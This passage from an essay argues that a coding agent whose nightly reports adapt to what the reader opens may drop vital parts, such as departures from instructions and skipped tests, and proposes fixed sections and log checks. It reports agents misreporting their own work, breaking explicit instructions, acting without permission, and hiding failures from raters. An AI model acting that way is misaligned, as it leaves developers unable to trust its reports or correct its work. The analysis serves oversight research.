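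Pulse also had much less of importance to leave out than a coding agent does. If it stopped suggesting tomato varieties to someone who gave those cards a thumbs-down, that person missed only gardening tips. Its cards were mainly about the user's interests and plans, whereas the programmer's report covers what an agent did to a payment system.

Agents that write research reports come closer to learning what a report should contain. In *DRACULA*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) had 19 computer scientists use one such agent for five weeks. Before writing each report, the agent proposed changes such as adding a section on datasets or explaining ideas through analogies. In total, the scientists made 8,103 yes-or-no choices about which changes they wanted.

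The researchers then tested how well GPT-5 could predict these choices. Random guessing would score about 0.50. GPT-5 scored 0.61 when given examples from all users and 0.68 when given only the past choices of the person it was predicting. With rules that people had written to describe their ideal system, it scored 0.60. As in the study of work emails by Lai and colleagues, people's past choices predicted their next ones better than their general statements about what they wanted.

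In a follow-up, 18 of the scientists asked ten more questions each. The agent now proposed changes based on different information, and these are the shares that the scientists selected:

| Basis for the proposed changes | Share selected |
|---|---|
| The person's past choices | 85.7% |
| The question alone | 81.7% |
| Preferences the person had written down | 74.1% |
| Research papers reflecting the person's interests | 68.2% |

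Learning from a person's past choices gave the best result, but it beat ignoring the person altogether by only four percentage points. When people looked again at some of their old questions after five months, they often chose differently. Their new choices matched their old ones about as closely as GPT-5's predictions did (0.67 and 0.66). One person first wanted a report to open with definitions because they suited its audience, but later rejected them as too obvious. An agent that had learned "include definitions" from the first choice would have been wrong about the next report.

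The agent asked the scientists before leaving anything out, so they could see what they were turning down, unlike someone reading a report that has already been shortened. When they rejected a change, it was often because it would narrow the report too much.

Deep Cognition, another research agent, learns from what people do while it works. *Interaction As Intelligence Part 1* (Ye, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a component that treats a user's edits, choice of sources and feedback as rewards or criticism, and uses them to guide how the agent searches and writes during the session. Thirteen graduate students rated its reports at 4.1 out of 5 on average when they could intervene, and 2.5 when they could not. The students could also pause the agent, correct it and add what they knew, so we can't attribute the difference to learned preferences. They rated reports from Google's Gemini higher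 for coverage and relevance.

Testing such systems without real users is risky. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) built a research agent that infers a person's interests from papers they select instead of from their reactions. It did well in automated tests with simulated users, but 21 people who tried it in interviews revealed nine kinds of error that those tests had missed, such as overstating the user's expertise or drifting from the question. Language models asked to predict whether these people would be satisfied never did better than always guessing the most common answer.

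### How to measure what an adaptive report loses

None of these systems uses what its user opens to learn what to include in a work report, and none of these studies measures what reports would lose if an agent learned this way. Coco learns when to interrupt, Pulse took ratings and requests about topics, and the research agents learn from users' deliberate choices or edits. Cursor's live training uses reactions to its agent's work, but the company has not described learning from which parts of a report people open.

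A developer could run such an experiment with existing methods. It could randomly give half its users a fixed report and the other half one that adapts to what they open, while keeping every log. After two months, it could write questions about each night's work from the log, as Xu and colleagues did, and test how many a reader can answer from each kind of report. People who haven't seen the reports would first have to mark the questions whose answers a user would act on. If the adaptive reports scored lower only on questions about the names of test scripts, they would be working as intended. If they also scored lower on questions about skipped refund tests, the agent would have learned to leave out something its users needed.

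## Which findings carry over to agent reports

Nobody has published such an experiment, so any forecast about adaptive reports has to argue from recommenders. The argument runs as follows:

1. The agent chooses what to include in a report by how the reader reacted to earlier reports.
2. A part that the agent leaves out gets no reactions.
3. Reactions are an imperfect measure of usefulness.
4. The agent, or the developer who trains it, keeps whatever gets better reactions.
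5. Therefore useful parts of the report will disappear.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. An imperfect measure might err only by keeping useless parts, and an agent might move an unpopular part down the page without deleting it. The conclusion also depends on some useful parts getting few reactions, the agent being able to remove a part altogether, and nothing bringing that part back.

A developer can make the first premise false by letting an agent change only the order and format of its reports. That is probably the best reply to the whole argument. But an agent might start dropping parts even if nobody decided it should. If it has a file of what its reader opens and an instruction to keep reports short, leaving out the unopened parts is an obvious way to comply.

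The second premise is true of openings almost by definition. The programmer can still react in other ways, such as asking about tests or complaining about a bug, but only after noticing that something is missing. An agent could learn from these reactions, much as Coco treats later signs of trouble as evidence that it should have spoken up.

Evidence from search engines and social media strongly supports the third premise. The errors also don't cancel, because an agent that leaves parts out of its reports corrects only its overestimates.

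The fourth premise describes what Cursor does with its coding agent, except that Cursor looks at whether people keep the agent's edits, not at what they open. A developer can also reward parts of an agent's output differently. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* (2025) describes an experimental method in which a model answers and then writes a "confession" about how well it followed its instructions and whether it cut corners. Willison (2026) quotes the OpenAI researchers explaining that they reward the confession only for honesty, and that a model that admits to bad behaviour keeps whatever reward the behaviour earned.

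If a developer trained the part on departures this way, its training would not depend on how often readers opened it. But an agent can't confess to a departure it hasn't noticed. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* attributes most failed confessions to this kind of confusion, not to an attempt to mislead. An honest confession also doesn't help the programmer if the agent puts it in a collapsed section at the bottom of the page.

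### Asking, reading the log, or waiting for the bug

If the agent drops a useful part of its report, the programmer may still get the information by asking for it. The agents that Xu and colleagues tested answered nearly all questions about their own work correctly, but the programmer has to know what to ask.

The programmer could get around this by asking every morning, "Did you depart from my instructions?" But they would have to keep asking for the missing part themselves, and they would be relying on the agent's account of itself. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 16,118 episodes in which a developer pushed back against something an agent had done, drawn from 20,574 real sessions. In 22.6% of the episodes, the agent had misreported its own work. More than a quarter of those misreports overlapped with a broken instruction, typically because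 the agent claimed to have met a condition the developer had set when it hadn't.

The log also survives when the report leaves something out. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a proposal for standard session records, notes that current software can record a full run, including the prompts, the agent's reasoning, its replies, and every tool use with its result. It adds that such a log doesn't by itself establish the session's outcome. The programmer's log might show that the agent installed the new payment library, but not whether refunds work.

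People also miss errors when they do read an agent's record. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, in each of which 12 people checked the work of a web-browsing agent. In the first study, participants could follow the agent step by step and correct it. When they asked it to compare annual passes with daily tickets for an aquarium, 10 of 12 attempts still ended with a wrong answer. One participant ordering pizza read in the agent's record that the cart held three items and believed it, but the cart held only two.

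The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they had missed an error. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. These were small studies of web tasks, so the numbers may not apply to code. But the studies give little reason to expect an unsuspecting programmer to find an omission by browsing the log.

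The remaining reply, that failed work eventually shows, is right about the main result but less convincing about the three refund tests. If the new library can't take payments, customers will complain within hours, whatever the report left out. But a fault in refunds shows up only when someone asks for their money back, and the assumption that the shop sells only in euros might cause no trouble until the first order from Switzerland. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), the interview study of 17 developers, found that some of them treat test results as a guarantee that the code is correct. Such a developer might stop checking after reading "212 tests, all passed" in a report that doesn't mention the three that didn't run.

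Repairs also depend on somebody noticing the problem. Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 9% of their episodes. Of the episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91% and corrected itself unprompted in 3%.

### A part that matters four times in 200 reports

How often a programmer opens a part of a report is an especially poor guide to its value when the part rarely matters but missing it wastes a lot of time. Suppose the programmer gets 200 reports, and the "departures from instructions" part matters in four of them. Each time they miss it, they lose five hours, perhaps because they have to trace a fault back to the settings file. Reading the part takes 20 seconds, so reading it in all 200 reports would take about 67 minutes, compared with the 20 hours lost by missing it all four times.

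| What happens to the part | Reading time | Important departures missed | Hours lost to them | Total cost in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The programmer reads it every morning | 67 minutes | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| The programmer opens it on a random 5% of mornings | 3 minutes | 3.8 | 19 | 19.1 |
| The agent drops it | 0 | 4 | 20 | 20 |

In general, if a part matters with probability *p*, missing it costs *L* and reading it costs *c*, reading it every time pays when

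*p* > *c* / *L*

Five hours is 18,000 seconds, so the threshold is 20 ÷ 18,000, or one report in 900. The part on departures matters in one report in 50, which is 18 times the threshold, but the programmer opened it on only one morning in 20, the lowest rate of the eight parts. The agent can use openings to estimate how often the programmer looks at a part, but they contain no information about *L*.

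The result depends heavily on how much time a missed departure wastes. If it wasted 15 minutes instead of five hours, the threshold would be once in 45 reports, and reading the part every time wouldn't quite be worth it. Nor does the calculation justify reading everything. At 20 seconds each, all eight parts would take almost nine hours over 200 reports, and knowing that a run cost $38 is unlikely to save that much time. The calculation also assumes that the programmer understands what they read. If reading prevented only half of the losses, the threshold would double from once in 900 reports to once in 450.

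A good heading makes the part much quicker to read. "Changed one line in a settings file you told me to leave alone" takes about two seconds to read, which lowers the threshold to once in 9,000 reports. The programmer would then never need to open the part, so the agent would record zero interest in it.

The data from Tang and colleagues suggest that once in 50 is plausible. About 38% of their episodes involved an agent violating an explicit instruction, or roughly three such episodes for every ten sessions. Most were minor. Across all kinds of episode, the developer lost only effort or trust in 90.5% of cases. Damage to the project or another system occurred about once in 15 sessions. Damage that was hard to reverse occurred only 11 times, or once in about 1,870 sessions, and most of those cases involved an agent doing something it lacked permission to do, such as finalizing a release without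 confirmation. If only damage this serious mattered, each incident would have to waste more than about ten hours to justify reading the part every time.

These rates come from public logs of sessions in which developers often worked alongside the agent, and they cover only what the developers noticed and objected to. They exclude any departure that an agent kept out of its report and nobody discovered.

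### What differs between a feed and a report

Some differences weaken the comparison with recommenders. Someone scrolling through videos usually has no task to finish, so there is no obvious test of whether the visit went well. The programmer wants a shop that can take payments, and can judge the agent by that. A platform also has to balance its users against advertisers and the people who post, while the coding agent works for one person, who gives the instructions, reads the report, and can say what they want to know. The programmer can also check much of the report, for example by using the log to see whether 212 tests passed, but there is no comparable way to check whether a video was worth watching.

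These differences make an adaptive report less likely to tempt people into reading things they regret. They do less to prevent omissions, because readers can check for a missing fact only if they know there is something to check.

The programmer's agent also has less data to learn from, which makes the problem worse. It sends one report a night, while a short-video platform can make hundreds of recommendations a day to one person. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) first trained an assistant on the behaviour of 1,000 people played by a language model, then let it adapt to each real user from simple feedback. The 34 participants reported higher satisfaction and trust as it adapted. Such training could help an agent choose a tone or a time to interrupt. It seems riskier as a guide to what a report can omit, because if the simulated readers never care about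 skipped tests, the agent will start out assuming that real readers don't either.

X ranks posts by strangers, so a post describing a failure doesn't make its ranking model look worse. The coding agent describes its own failures, and training on the programmer's approval can favour leaving them out. Unlike a platform, which only chooses whether to show a post, the agent can also reword what it reports. It can keep a part in every report while gradually removing the information from it, and a count of which parts appear would not detect the loss. When Xu and colleagues added a bare mention of a missing fact to a report, readers could answer no more questions than before.

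People who read an agent's report also have no other source of information about its work. When Meta removed most reshared posts from people's feeds, those people knew less about the news, even though they could still watch television or talk to their neighbours. Only the agent was working on the payment system at 3 a.m., so nobody else can report what happened.

### Finding by finding

The verdicts in this table depend on whether each finding's cause is also present in an adaptive report. Nobody has measured these effects in such reports, so their sizes are unknown.

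| Finding | What it depends on | Does an adaptive report meet the condition? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| People choose items near the top more often | Readers scan a list and may stop partway | Partly, since there are only eight headings | Carries over in part |
| People who don't click may already have their answer | The preview can contain the answer | Yes, if the heading is informative | Carries over |
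| Engagement can rise while the reader's benefit falls | The content is tempting or slow to get to the point | Padding is likely, temptation is not | Carries over in part |
| A system stops learning about what it hides | Feedback comes only from items it shows | Yes, if the agent can drop parts | Carries over |
| Exploration uncovers hidden demand | Many users share the cost of looking | Only if the developer pools many readers' reactions | Carries over in part |
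| Exposure strengthens interest until a few items take over | Clicks strengthen interest and nothing resets it | No, because each new job and bug changes what the reader needs | Does not carry over |
| Personalized suggestions narrowed podcast listening by 11.5% | People choose among many kinds of entertainment | No, and variety isn't the purpose of a report | Does not carry over |
| Recommendations can make people's choices more alike | One model learns from everybody | Only if the developer trains on many readers | Carries over in part |
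| Ranking can change political attitudes | The feed contains political posts | No | Does not carry over |
| People know less after a platform removes some content | Other sources don't make up for the loss | Yes, and there are fewer other sources | Carries over |
| Switching an algorithm off doesn't undo its effects | Something the algorithm changed remains | The agent's file of learned habits may remain | Carries over in part |
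| A long-term reward favours changing the user | Training counts later reactions, and tastes can change | Only if the developer trains the agent that way | Carries over in part |
| Models learn to hide failures from the people who rate them | The raters can't see the failure | Yes, if the developer trains on those ratings | Carries over |

The finding on political attitudes does not carry over to agent reports. On X, the effect appeared among people who saw more political posts from one side, and it apparently lasted because they kept following the accounts that wrote those posts. A report on refund tests contains no political posts and gives the programmer no accounts to follow. An omission from the report could certainly change what the programmer believes about the payment system, but the table covers that in a separate row, as the loss of a fact.

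The missing-data problem doesn't depend on psychology, so it would affect a report about refunds just as it affects a feed of cooking videos.

### What should stay in every report

The most direct remedy is to include a few fixed parts in every report, whether or not anyone opens them. The rare-event calculation suggests choosing parts that would be harmful to miss, such as departures, skipped tests and assumptions. Reading them takes a few seconds a day, and people may stop noticing a line that nearly always reads "none".

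Xu and colleagues tested something close to this by adding summaries to agents' existing reports. A free-form summary raised the share of questions that a reader could answer only from 51.2% to 51.8%. A summary with a set structure raised it to 59.7%, and one that covered the kinds of information missing from earlier reports raised it to 68.6%. Much of that last gain seems to come from extra length, because the summary was about 5,700 characters long, compared with 1,600 for the free-form one. When the researchers rewrote whole reports at a fixed length, targeting those kinds of information had no detectable advantage over ordinary rewriting.

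Telling a model to include something doesn't guarantee that it will. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had models handle simulated customer-service cases and told them to end every message with a tag for the current stage of the work. Of 11 models, seven included the tag at least 93% of the time and four at most about 10%. The tags were also often wrong. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5, gave the right stage 87 to 89% of the time once the work was finished, but only 6 to 12% while it was under way. After the researchers allowed for its unusual formatting, the newer GPT-6 Astra was right every time in the middle of a task but only 48% of the time at the end, when it tended to describe finished work as unfinished.

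It would therefore be safer for ordinary software to print the fixed headings and fill in what it can from the log, such as the number of tests run and the files changed. The agent would still have to supply the assumptions.

With those parts guaranteed, the agent could go on learning the order and format of the report. The programmer could still read every part, so the agent would keep getting data and could correct an estimate that was too low. The programmer would also get most of the convenience of an adaptive report, with the result at the top and next steps second. However, a reader who stops after the first line would miss anything at the bottom of the page. No experiment on agent reports has compared learning the order with learning what to include, so the argument for this remedy is based on how the missing-data problem works.

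A part at the bottom needs some way of getting back to the top. Kumar (2026), in *Context Graphs for Proactive Enterprise Agents*, proposes one for workplace notifications. After a notification about, say, an overdue ticket, the system holds back further ones about the same ticket for four hours, unless the problem has become more severe. Kumar also limits how much the system's record of past reactions can count. Each notification gets a score between 0 and 1:

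score = 0.35 × urgency + 0.30 × relevance + 0.20 × fit + 0.15 × confidence

Only "fit" reflects what this user has acted on before. By Kumar's formulas, urgency is never below 0.5, and relevance is 1 for anything the user is responsible for. Such an item therefore scores at least 0.475 (0.175 from urgency plus 0.30 from relevance), which is above the 0.45 threshold for showing it, even if the user has ignored every similar notification. It could still be left out if five other items score higher.

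In the morning report, a change to a code comment could stay folded away, while a change to a file that the programmer had put off limits would go to the top. Severity is hard to measure without relying on which items the programmer opens or on the agent's opinion of its own conduct. Software can easily check changes against a list of protected files, but it has more trouble recognizing a bad assumption. Kumar's evidence is also thin, consisting of three generic case studies by the system's only author.

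Occasional exploration helps much less with rare events. If the agent restores the dropped part in one report out of 20, at random, the chance that at least one of the four important departures falls on one of those nights is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Google could explore with little downside because it had billions of users. For one reader, exploration is worth using only for parts that are often useful, such as the list of changed files.

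It would help to choose the nights less randomly. For example, an agent could bring back every dropped part of the report for a few nights after the programmer complains. In Tang and colleagues' data, 52% of sessions that followed one with a problem had a problem themselves, compared with 34% of other sessions in the same projects.

### Asking readers and showing them the rules

The agent could also ask people what they want reported. It has to raise the question itself, because people seldom adjust a system unprompted. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) built a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that asks short questions while people watch, such as whether they want more videos like this one, and adjusts the feed to their answers. For ten days, some of their 15 participants used this version, and the rest used one that they had to adjust themselves.

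| | With questions | Without questions |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to their stated preferences, per person | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Share of the feed that people wanted to see | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of viewing time spent on it | 58.7% | 21.0% |

People rated both versions about equally easy to use, so the questions don't seem to have been a burden. Without the questions, people tended to forget that the system existed. With 15 participants, the exact sizes of the differences are unreliable, but the gap in how often people adjusted their preferences is too wide to dismiss. The version with questions also adjusted the feed automatically, while the other did so only when people started the process, so the questions alone don't explain the better feed.

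A concrete question in a report can also tell the programmer what was left out. If the agent asks, "Three refund tests did not run. Should I always tell you about skipped tests?", the programmer learns about the skipped tests whatever they answer. Answering one such question a week would take a few minutes a year. The agent would have to ask again from time to time because the answers go out of date, as they did for the computer scientists who chose differently when they looked at the same questions five months later.

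People can also overrule what a system has learned by giving it instructions in plain language. In *CTRL-Rec*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025) had 19 users of the film site Letterboxd type requests, which could be as loose as "find older movies I would like". The recommender scored how well each film fitted the request and added that score to its usual prediction of what the person would like. Users rated their control over the recommendations at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.4 when they had only filters for genre and decade, and their satisfaction at 5.7, compared with 4.9. They marked about the same share of films as interesting, even though the researchers had given the request almost all of the weight. The programmer's instruction "always tell me if you touch a protected file" should be a fixed rule, because a low opening rate could outweigh it if it were only one more score in a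 sum.

An adaptive report could also list what the agent has learned, with a button to undo each item. One entry might read, "No longer included: departures from instructions, opened on 1 of 20 mornings." The programmer would then know that the omitted part exists and could ask about it. A reset would also clear habits the agent learned on an earlier project.

*How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (Liu, Shivaram and colleagues, 2024), a study of political news, suggests what people might do with such controls. The researchers recruited 102 Americans in late 2021, and each person spent about an hour rating 30 articles. Half could only vote articles up or down. The other half also saw which topics and political positions the system had inferred they preferred, and could change these with sliders.

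Extremeness ran from 0 for neutral articles to 2 for the most partisan. People with sliders who started with fairly or very partisan recommendations made them less extreme by about 0.4, while the recommendations of similar people without sliders hardly changed. For people with sliders who started with the least partisan articles, recommendations became more partisan by 0.15 on average, while those of similar people without sliders became slightly less partisan. The political variety of the recommendations fell by about the same amount in both halves.

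Each group in these comparisons had only about 17 people, and the differences between people with and without sliders would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. The effect on awareness seems clearer. At first, people without sliders agreed that they had seen a diverse set of articles. Far fewer agreed after the researchers showed them a chart of the articles' political positions. People with sliders felt they had learned more about how such systems work, but enjoyed using theirs less.

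So visible rules help people notice what a system is doing, and controls help them get what they want, which may be something narrower. A programmer with a delete button might well remove the part on departures after 19 uneventful mornings. It would make sense to give readers full control over order and detail, but to ask them to confirm before removing a fixed part, and to show them in the same prompt when that part last contained something important.

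### Checking the report against the log

Software that compares reports with logs, such as the detector Yang and colleagues built, already catches most false claims. But it checks only the claims in the report, so it can't catch omissions. To catch those, it has to search the log for events the report should mention, such as a change to a protected file or a command that can't be undone. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed, only 0.3% of actions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a whole folder. At that rate, nightly runs of 59 actions would produce about one match every six nights, few enough for the report to list them all.

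Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also suggest marking any claim about an outcome, such as "all tests pass", that no action in the log verified. They would show the agent's original plan beside the report and the log so readers can see which planned steps never happened. This matters for skipped tests because a test that the agent never tried to run leaves no entry in the log. To find it, the software needs a list of the tests that should have run, and that list must come from the project itself, not from the agent.
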